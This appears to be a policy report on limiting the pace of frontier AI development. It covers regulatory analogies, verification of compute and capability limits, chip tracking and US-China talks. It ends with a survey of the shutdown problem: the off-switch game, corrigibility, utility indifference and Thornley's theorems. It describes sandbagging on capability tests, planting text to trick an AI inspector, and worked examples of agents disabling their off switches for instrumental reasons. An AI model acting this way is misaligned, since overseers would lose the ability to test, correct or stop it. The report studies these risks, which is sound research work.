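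The FDA's caution did not protect everyone, because the company had already given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug. Some of their patients had babies with birth defects. An AI approval rule that starts at public release would likewise not protect people from systems used before release.

Approval takes years, mostly because of testing. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of an approval regime is the experiments companies must run, and trials on people commonly take six years or more. The FDA's own review often took over two years until a 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Its targets are now about 12 months from application for an ordinary new drug and 8 months for a priority one. More money and staff can therefore shorten a review a great deal, but an agency funded partly by industry fees may become reluctant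 to displease the industry.

Even long trials miss some dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after another trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators often approve a drug on condition that the company keeps studying it, but companies are slow to comply once they can sell it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A regulator that approved Alder on condition of more testing could avoid such delays by making the approval expire unless the results arrived on time.

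The comparison with AI fails mainly because the examiners are looking for different kinds of harm. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they can measure the damage in standard ways and count how often it occurs among thousands of patients. Examiners of a frontier model may be looking for a disaster that has never happened and could happen only once. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to provoke bad behaviour in a model with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

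A rejected drug also does little harm on a shelf, but a rejected AI model can still do harm if thieves copy its weights. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether an approval rule for AI would have to cover training runs or the data centres that store the weights.

Other parts of the drug regime could carry over to AI more easily. A pharmaceutical company behaves well toward the FDA partly because its future profits depend on drugs the agency has yet to approve. AI developers release new models far more often, so they would have even more reason to keep a regulator's trust. The same dependence would give officials the leverage that Castro fears.

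The history of drug regulation also weakens the argument that strict rules inevitably drive an industry towards laxer countries. European drug rules were once looser than American ones but moved towards the American standard. However, a drug company needs a country's approval to sell its product there, while American users can simply download a foreign open-weight model.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

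The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before it carries passengers. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. Pilot training, maintenance and accident investigations contributed to this record along with certification, but an industry can clearly operate under strict approval and still sell its products worldwide.

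The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this system. Boeing applied for certification in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. During development, the company extended it to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. The FAA staff who set the pilot training requirements did not know this and agreed to leave MCAS out of them. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA staff about the change.

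The FAA also relied on Boeing for much of the checking. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf, because the agency lacks the staff to examine everything itself. A committee of the House of Representatives found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, which was long enough to be catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the result but did not report it to the agency.

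The FAA had every formal power that supporters of AI approval want. It could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, demanded more tests or required different training. These powers were of little use while Boeing controlled the information and had a strong commercial reason to avoid extra pilot training. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it relied on a developer's own test results, or on evaluators that the developer chose and paid. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

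Boeing's late change to MCAS also resembles an update to an AI model. The FAA certified the MAX as an amendment to a design from the 1960s, so reviewers could concentrate on what was new. This works only if the manufacturer tells them about every important change. With an AI model, even the developer may not know what an update has changed until someone tests the model.

Foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's judgment of the MAX. After the second crash, China and then Europe grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and Europe's regulator reviewed it independently before letting it fly again. AISI could provide a similar second opinion on American models and might catch what a domestic regulator missed.

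Withdrawing an approval is also much easier with aircraft than with AI systems. Fewer than 400 MAX jets were in service in March 2019, and staff at any airport could see whether one was flying. After grounding the jets, regulators could spend 20 months examining the repairs without worrying about hidden copies.

### Review times and the pace of releases

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The median time a model has stayed at the top of the index is about seven weeks. The table compares the lengths of several reviews with that period.

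| Review | Time taken | Multiple of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, from limited preview to clearance | 12 days | 0.2 |
| Maximum under the June 2026 order | 30 days | 0.6 |
| Average filing in Beijing | 2 months | 1.2 |
| FDA target, priority drug | 8 months | 5 |
| FDA target, ordinary drug | 12 months | 7 |
| FAA certification of the 737 MAX | 5 years | 38 |

A year's wait is tolerable for a drug that may sell for more than a decade. A frontier model held back for a year would probably reach the public after developers had built several better ones, and much of the evidence about attacks and safeguards would be out of date by then. A review of a month or two looks more practical, but a model could still lose its lead before the review ended.

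A model still has some value after it loses the lead, however. The seven-week figure is the time it takes for any developer to overtake the leader, and a single company's releases are further apart than that. If every company's models waited two months, customers would get each one two months late, but in nearly the same order. Uneven delays are the greater commercial danger, because a company whose review took six months while its rival's took one could miss its entire period in the lead. A regulator would therefore have to keep review times similar as well as short.

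Some of the times in the table also overstate the delay. The FAA's five-year certification ran alongside Boeing's design work, so it did not add five years to the project. The 12 days for GPT-5.6, by contrast, exclude the time before the preview when officials already had information about the model. An AI regulator could likewise start its review during training, test several saved versions and leave only the last checks for the finished model. It would need access to models that the developer had not yet decided to release. The American order makes such access voluntary, and the Chinese filing system does not require it.

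## Can a limit on pace be measured and verified?

There is no direct measure of the pace of AI development, so a law would have to limit something that rises with it. Proposals use training compute, the share of computing power that goes to research, the measured capability of models, or the work that AI does in AI R&D. Compute is the easiest of these to count, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a system is. The use of AI in research is closer to what supporters of a limit fear, but it is much harder for outsiders to observe.

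### Training compute

To check a training run, an inspector would multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, then compare the result with the company's purchase records, electricity use and job logs (a computing cluster's records of each task). A run as large as Alder's would be hard to hide. It would keep 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips busy for about three months at 40 percent of their rated speed, and Scher notes that one H100 uses about as much power as an average home.

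A company could still evade a compute cap while technically complying with it. It could stop a training run just below the cap and treat the next stage of training as a separate product. It could also use a larger model, perhaps another firm's, to generate training data for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. To close these gaps, the law would have to count all the compute behind a model, including the compute behind any models that generated its training data.

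A fixed cap on compute also restricts capability less each year as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a run at the cap after two years can match a run that would have needed 3 × 3 = 9 times as much compute at the start. The last column of the table shows how much compute a developer would need after two years to match Alder, which took 3 × 10^26 operations.

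| Yearly fall in compute needed | Value of a run at the cap after two years | Operations needed to match Alder after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 36 times | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 100 times | 3 × 10^24 |

In every row, a new model as capable as Alder would not exceed California's threshold of 10^26 operations. In the last two rows, it would not exceed the European threshold of 10^25 either.

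Published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls differ widely. In 2024 Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that, for language models, it halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. The Institute for Progress thinks the yearly fall may be at least tenfold. Its figure also includes gains from post-training, better data and the software around a model, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. A regulator concerned with what the finished system can do would need the broader figure.

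To stop the cap from loosening as algorithms improve, officials would have to lower it each year by the same factor as that improvement. If they assumed threefold progress a year and the true rate was sixfold, the cap would be four times too loose after two years. A cap on single runs would also do little to slow algorithmic progress, because researchers can test new ideas in many small runs. MIRI's proposed research ban is meant to close this gap.

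### The share of compute spent on research

Requiring AI companies to use a minimum share of their computing power to serve customers, such as the 70 percent that the AI Futures Project suggests, would have a large effect immediately. According to IFP, the leading companies now use more of it to develop new models than to serve customers.

Auditors would compare the jobs a company labels as customer work with its bills and customer contracts. They could also check network traffic, since chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips serving separate customers. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh.

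A company could meet the minimum on paper by selling inference to a subsidiary that does research for it. It could also serve customers with its oldest chips. If the 5 percent of chips reserved for research were three times as fast as the rest, they would provide almost 14 percent of the company's computing power. The rule would therefore have to count operations instead of chips, and include machines the company rents from others, at home and abroad.

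### Measured capability

To verify a limit on capability, inspectors would run the same tests at regular intervals on each company's models, including those used only internally. The AI Futures Project suggests using a score such as Epoch's Capabilities Index and keeping some of the tests secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

Existing measures of pace give different results. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026. A regulator using Anthropic's figures might have ordered a slowdown that summer that Epoch's figures would not have justified. Results also depend on which skill is measured. IFP puts the doubling time at roughly seven months for software engineering and five for cyber abilities, so a rule against doubling in less than six months would forbid only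 the pace in cyber abilities.

A developer close to the limit could train its model to do badly on the tests, a practice researchers call sandbagging. Inspectors might detect this by training a copy of the model on the tested tasks to see whether its score jumps, and by using AI auditors to search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging. A developer could also spread its progress over several specialised models, none of which improves enough to exceed the limit.

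### The use of AI in AI research

IFP's list of what outsiders would need to know about automated research includes changes in the number of human researchers, how often people review the AI's work, how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. A company could easily make most of these figures misleading. If the rule required human review, an employee could approve a hundred experiments in an hour without reading them, and the company could report that a person had reviewed every one.

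A model's age is easier to check than its contribution to research. Under the nine-month wait described earlier, an inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the weights when training ended, then confirm that the company's research tools used only models that were old enough. If the company retrained an old model on the newest model's answers, the fingerprint would change and the wait would start again.

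But researchers could ask the newest model questions through an ordinary customer account, since it would already be public. A waiting rule would therefore probably slow large automated research systems, which leave extensive logs, more than it would slow an engineer asking for advice.

### Auditors, whistleblowers and the Institute for Progress plan

IFP's 23 recommendations are meant to prepare the government for a limit without imposing one now. Even if a company crossed one of IFP's danger thresholds and had to shift resources away from its riskiest research, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

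IFP thinks enforcement within the United States may already be possible without new technology, because companies fear legal action. It recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside AI companies. Those staff could ask why a computing job ran at midnight or sit in on a planning meeting, which an inspector who only reviews records can't do. The AI Futures Project advises choosing the auditors and settling their access before a limit begins, since a company could otherwise spend the first months arguing over who may see what.

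Auditors still depend partly on employees to tell them which projects are missing from the official records. IFP supports a federal bill to protect those who report dangers. But whistleblowing could become less effective as automation spreads. A secret training project that needs 50 engineers today might later need three, and each of them would be easier to identify as the source of a leak.

IFP's plan would require companies to publish how they manage the risks of automated research, but would let them choose whether to disclose most figures on research automation and compute use. A limit on pace would depend on those figures, and a company planning to exceed the limit would have good reason to withhold them. Before setting a limit, Congress would therefore have to require companies to report the figures to the government, at least confidentially.

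### Verification between rival countries

Rival governments can't rely on each other's courts, and none would want foreign auditors reading its companies' secrets. Researchers are therefore working on ways to check what chips are doing while revealing as little else as possible.

Power meters are among the simplest verification tools. Training usually produces large, coordinated peaks in power use as thousands of chips work in step, while inference tends to use power more evenly. IFP cites early evidence that the two are easy to tell apart when nobody is trying to cheat. But an operator could make training look like inference, with some loss of efficiency, or tamper with the meter.

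In a spot check, an automatic system re-runs a sample of the jobs that a data centre has declared and compares the results. If 1 percent of the declarations were false, re-running 299 random jobs would give a 95 percent chance of including at least one that was falsely declared. Spot checks can't detect jobs run on chips that the other country never declared.

Scher describes a limit on the speed of connections between groups of, for example, 64 chips. In large training runs, each group processes different data and exchanges updates with the others after every step, so slow connections make the run inefficient. Answering customers' requests requires little traffic between groups, so the limit would barely affect it. Better methods for training across distant machines would make the limit less effective.

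Chips could also report securely on the code they run, and some already do to a limited extent. A government that owns the chips can take them apart and look for ways to falsify the reports, so Scher considers current chips too insecure for this purpose. IFP also suggests a trusted AI inspector that would read confidential records, report only whether there was a breach and then have its memory wiped. The party being inspected could plant text in those records to trick the AI.

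None of these methods is ready, and by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. IFP wants CAISI and the industry to form a consortium that would lend researchers expensive hardware, offer prizes and build a data centre designed for verification. In one proposed contest, each team would run a small cluster under a mock agreement, such as a ban on training, and could win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

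Such a contest would expose weaknesses that a friendly demonstration would miss, though IFP accepts that the teams couldn't match a national intelligence service. It also warns that some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as a rule that allows a type of training only if its aim is to make models safer.

Every method depends on finding the chips. The largest data centres are easier to find because they draw as much power as a town and their owners usually announce them. New chips are also traceable in principle, since by Scher's estimate about three factories make nearly all the processors. IFP proposes that chipmakers track their customers and that the Commerce Department keep a registry of chips. Intelligence agencies would use satellite images, infrared sensors and supply-chain records to look for undeclared sites. Small data centres and chips sold before the registry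 began would be much harder to find.

### What the Megaspeed case suggests about tracking chips

American export controls already require officials to track AI chips across borders. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba. The dollar figure comes from Bloomberg's review of trade records. At Scher's rough prices, that sum would buy between 120,000 and 180,000 H100s, more than Alder's three-month training run needed.

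The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. The department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts purchases of American technology, until 23 November 2026. By then, reports about a former Megaspeed executive's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive had turned the case into a political scandal.

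*US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, by Eastland and Diaz, reports that the Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies would divert advanced chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and prosecutors have not charged it, so the case doesn't prove smuggling, but it shows how slowly the government acted on its own suspicions. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

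Seventeen months passed between Nvidia's decision to stop selling to the company and the blacklisting. A chip registry would not have prevented this delay, because officials already suspected the company. A company that broke a pace limit could train several generations of models in that time.

Experts also disagree about what the listing achieved. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says it will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because the department left out a designation that extends the restrictions to goods made abroad. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced chips.

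Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. IFP reports the White House's claim that Kimi K3, which IFP calls the best current Chinese model, was trained on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, through cloud services that Chinese companies could legally rent. Even a perfect registry of chip locations would not have revealed this use, because the chips were where their owner said they were. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such remote access, but enforcing it will require cloud companies to know who their customers really are.

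Location checks could make smuggling harder. A server at a known place can send a chip a signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks by law.

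IFP estimates that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the American advantage in available computing power is only about tenfold. It attributes the difference to smuggling, approved sales, legal cloud rentals and weak enforcement against foreign chip factories. Approved sales and legal rentals were policy choices, so the smaller advantage only partly reflects how badly governments track hardware.

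### How far rivals trail

According to IFP, Chinese models and open-weight models both trail the leading American ones by around eight months. For China, that is the top of the AI Futures Project's range. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026.

Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind American ones and a limit cuts American progress to half speed. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, they would catch up in 16 months. If the limit also slowed them to three-quarters of their usual speed, they would need 32 months. The value of an American limit therefore depends heavily on how much foreign progress relies on American work.

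Chinese AI development clearly relies on American AI development to some extent, since Chinese companies rent American chips and learn from American models and algorithms. IFP cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. The companies behind such estimates benefit from protection against copying, so the figure may be too high. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case if chip controls were tightened as well.

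Theft could remove the American lead much faster. IFP says that well-resourced groups with state backing can already steal model weights, and that AI companies can't currently prevent it. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown might therefore increase the lead at the most dangerous levels of capability if companies used the time to secure their weights. Without better security, a slowdown would give thieves more time to steal them.

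A limit on large training runs would not stop small developers from improving an open-weight model, because that takes far less compute than training the original.

### The talks between the United States and China

An agreement with China would reduce the risk of being overtaken. In May 2026 Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors".

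At their September summit in Washington, the U.S. and Chinese leaders added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. But the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would trigger it, or what information each side would share, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, from the Greek outlet InfoCom.

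On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Neither Bessent's account of that meeting nor the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) mentions a limit on the pace of development.

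The two governments still disagree sharply on regulation. Xi called for coordination against AI risks, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Bessent as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause". China objected to the November rule on remote access to chips, which the United States regards as essential to its lead. Any deal on pace would probably have to cover chips too, because a country that expects tighter controls next year has a reason to train as much as it can now.

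IFP wants the dialogue to begin with guidelines for managing automated research and with a discussion of which verification tools each side would accept. Both governments could agree to this modest request without accepting a limit. In 2024 companies from both countries signed the Seoul commitments on frontier AI safety, which included no means of verification.

### What would settle the question

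Governments could test domestic enforcement before passing a limit. With the company's consent, a few of its employees would secretly move 5 percent of its chips to training that the limit would forbid, and resident auditors would try to detect the diversion within a month. Repeating the exercise at several companies would show how often auditors miss a violation, how often they accuse an honest team and how much the checks cost. If auditors missed most of the diversions, a limit based on compute shares would mainly restrain honest companies.

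A similar exercise could test chip tracking. The Commerce Department could choose 299 exported chips at random and ask to inspect each one. If every chip were at its recorded location, officials could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of exported chips were missing. They could also ask who had rented each chip during the previous month and check the answers against payment records.

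Epoch, AISI and the developers could test whether pace can be measured by each estimating the progress of the same models over the same six months, without seeing one another's results. A limit on capability would be workable if their estimates were close. If the estimates still differed as much as Epoch's and Anthropic's did in the summer of 2026, whether a company had broken the law would depend largely on which measure the regulator chose.

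Verifying a limit between countries is harder, because hidden data centres matter more than declared ones. The United States and China could start by each letting the other install power meters at one ordinary data centre, where the operator would be free to try to disguise its training runs. This would test the meters against realistic attempts at evasion without exposing either country's best models. But it would not show whether inspectors can find a site that a government is hiding, and only intelligence agencies may be able to judge that.

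## Will an AI system accept being shut down?

An operator can carry out a shutdown order most easily if the AI system obeys the command to stop. Ordinary software obeys because it can't plan around the command. An agent that plans ahead could work out that being shut down would keep it from finishing its task, and try to prevent the shutdown. The shutdown problem, as researchers call it, is the challenge of building capable agents that don't do this.

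Most of the theory describes an AI system as choosing whichever action scores highest on some measure. Its "goals" and "preferences" are shorthand for what it tends to choose and imply nothing about whether it has feelings. Language models fit this description only loosely, so experiments on them matter as much as the theory.

### Why a goal can lead to resistance

Suppose an agent's only goal is to finish a report worth 100 points, and there is a 10 percent chance that its operator will switch it off first. Its expected score is 90 points if it leaves the switch alone, and 99 if it can disable the switch by giving up 1 point. The agent therefore disables the switch, although nobody gave it a goal of staying on.

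The same calculation works for almost any goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Philosophers call self-preservation an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning it helps an agent achieve many different final goals.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes how Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically. In their models, an agent that enters the shutdown state can never leave it, so it can no longer reach any other outcome. If an agent can reach four outcomes by staying on and one by shutting down, and its goal is equally likely to favour any of the five, it will stay on in four cases out of five. Turner's group also conjectured that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. *Instrumental convergence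 and power-seeking* finds little argument for this step, and points out that avoiding shutdown would lead agents to disempower humanity only if they treated doing so as necessary for staying on.

An agent can also have conflicting goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usual argument that agents will resist shutdown leaves out goals such as respect for people's wishes. If the agent writing the report also counted disobeying its operator as a loss of 20 points, disabling the switch would be worth 79 points and leaving it alone would still be worth 90. Whether an agent resists therefore depends on how much weight its training gave each goal, and developers can't yet set those weights precisely.

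Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar studied how a trained agent might act in situations its training did not cover. They assumed the agent was equally likely to have learned any goal consistent with its training, and showed that in some new situations most of those goals would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because models apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned not to delete a customer's spreadsheets is also unlikely to delete a type of file it has never seen. By the same reasoning, a model that has often complied with shutdown requests would probably comply with an unfamiliar one, though nobody can say how reliably.

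### The off-switch game

The off-switch game describes a robot, which can stand for any AI system, that works for a person whose wishes it knows imperfectly. The robot has three options for a plan it is considering. It can carry out the plan at once, without letting the person intervene. It can propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, so a plan that harms the person is a loss for the robot too.

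Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to its plan being worth +10 and 0.2 to its being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A perfect overseer would allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so deferring to the overseer has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch working.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the overseer is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly. This is because the robot learns from the overseer's decision and loses nothing by deferring.

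Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20, or 8 − 12e. Acting at once is still worth 4, so the robot defers only if e is below one third.

The limit depends heavily on how confident the robot is. The plan brings a gain G with probability p and a loss B otherwise. If acting at once has a positive expected value, the robot defers only while e is below (1 − p)B / (pG + (1 − p)B). The table holds G at 10 and B at 20.

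| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is 99.9 percent sure of its plan would bypass an overseer who was wrong once in 400 decisions. It would do so even if its confidence was mistaken, which is when the overseer most needs the switch. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that the overseer is equally likely to err on every decision. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people err mostly when little is at stake, so deferring to them does less harm.

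A system should sometimes ignore its user. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a system built on this principle would obey a government's shutdown order only if it rated the officials' judgment highly enough, and under a shutdown law it has to obey however it rates them.

Developers could make a system less sure of itself, but a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking for permission and gets little done, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want, though in that model uncertainty doesn't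 guarantee that it will defer.

In the game, the overseer is also the robot's only source of information about the plan. If the robot could learn about people's wishes in another way, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself.

### Corrigibility and utility indifference

A system can be uncertain about what people want and still have the wrong idea of how to find out. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what produces that satisfaction. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist if anyone tried to stop it from drugging people by turning it off.

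*Corrigibility* (2015) calls for agents that accept correction even when their programmers have given them the wrong goal. It defines a corrigible agent as one that at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. Such an agent also tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and any agents it creates must be corrigible too. Much of the research focuses on a single shutdown command because, as *Human Control* (2023) notes, a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down.

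Designers can give an agent one score for doing its work and another for shutting down when someone presses a button, but a difference between the scores can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If it expects 50 points from its work and only 1 from shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down earns 100 points instead, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Penalties for manipulation don't solve this, because the agent gains by finding forms that the penalties don't cover.

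Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making the two outcomes equally attractive. Soares and colleagues analyse a version that adds an adjustment to the shutdown score:

adjustment = (expected work score if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown score if someone does)

In the example, the adjustment is 50 − 1 = 49, so the agent expects 50 points either way. If its prospects improve, the adjustment rises too. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button and will not give up any of its work score to make a press more or less likely.

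The agent also won't give up anything to keep the button working. Suppose it is building automated machinery. Machines that obey the button would earn it 50 points, and slightly faster machines that ignore the button would earn 50.01. The faster machines would make any shutdown a failure, so the shutdown score would fall from 1 to −1,000. But the adjustment would rise to 1,050.01 and cancel the loss exactly, so the agent would build the faster machines.

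The other fault is that the agent acts as if shutting down after bad news could prevent the bad news. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a device that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent's calculation uses only the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and those would now all be heads, so its expected score rises to 10. In a more dangerous setting, such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

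Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the coin problem, but found the machinery problem harder. They also pointed out that nobody had defined shutdown well enough for a complex system. An agent that controls heavy machinery on a building site could endanger people nearby if it stopped at once, but if it had to dismantle the half-finished building first, parts of the agent would keep running for days.

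### Safe interruptibility

Agents that learn by trial and error can develop another kind of resistance without reasoning about shutdown. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for outdoor work therefore falls to 0.5, ignoring the time spent going out. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have it fetch boxes.

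Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* says that an agent must not learn from one interruption to avoid the next. To meet this requirement, Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so that it doesn't look like part of the task. They prove that some standard learning methods then meet the requirement. One of them, Q-learning, estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will make the best possible choice next, so a forced stop doesn't lower the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, needs a small modification because it learns from what the agent actually does next, including forced stops.

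The proof has conditions that would trouble a regulator. If people interrupted every outdoor trip, the robot would never learn the value of working outside, so the interruption mechanism must sometimes fail early in training and become fully reliable only over time. The method also assumes that the developer specified the right rewards, but an emergency order would probably follow a discovery that something about the system was wrong.

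Safe interruptibility is mainly a guarantee about what an agent learns from being interrupted. But a language model learns a great deal about off switches from its training text, so it might plan to avoid a shutdown even if it has never been interrupted.

### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper's theorems suggest that these requirements conflict for many agents that satisfy reasonable-looking conditions.

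In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Most of the conditions are ordinary rules of consistent choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button and has no objection to tampering itself. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent a press, and one that prefers what it expects to happen if the button is pressed will reliably cause a press.

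*The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier version of the same paper, notes that patience makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for every year it runs. If it values each year half as much as the year before, its whole future is worth 20 points. If it values each year 99 percent as much, its future is worth 1,000. To cut the chance of an immediate shutdown by 10 percentage points, the impatient agent would give up at most 2 points and the patient one at most 100. Developers who want agents to carry out long projects have to make them patient.

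Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request from a person is evidence that something may be wrong. Suppose an agent expects to gain 20 points by carrying on, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would lose it 10,000 points. The expected value of carrying on is about 10 points. If an urgent request to stop raises the agent's estimate of the danger to 1 in 100, that value falls to about −80, and the agent does better by shutting down. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also have a reason not to tamper with the button after such a request, so it would not meet the theorem's condition about tampering.

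This reply works if training has gone at least moderately well, because the agent has to believe the warning and count harm to people as a serious loss. Thorstad thinks, plausibly, that an agent could be far from perfectly aligned and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. But people need the switch most when training has gone badly wrong, and the theorems can't show how likely that is.

### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

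In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes to solve the shutdown problem by training agents that have no preference about how long they run. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A POST agent can prefer one five-hour run to another, but has no preference between a five-hour run and a two-hour run.

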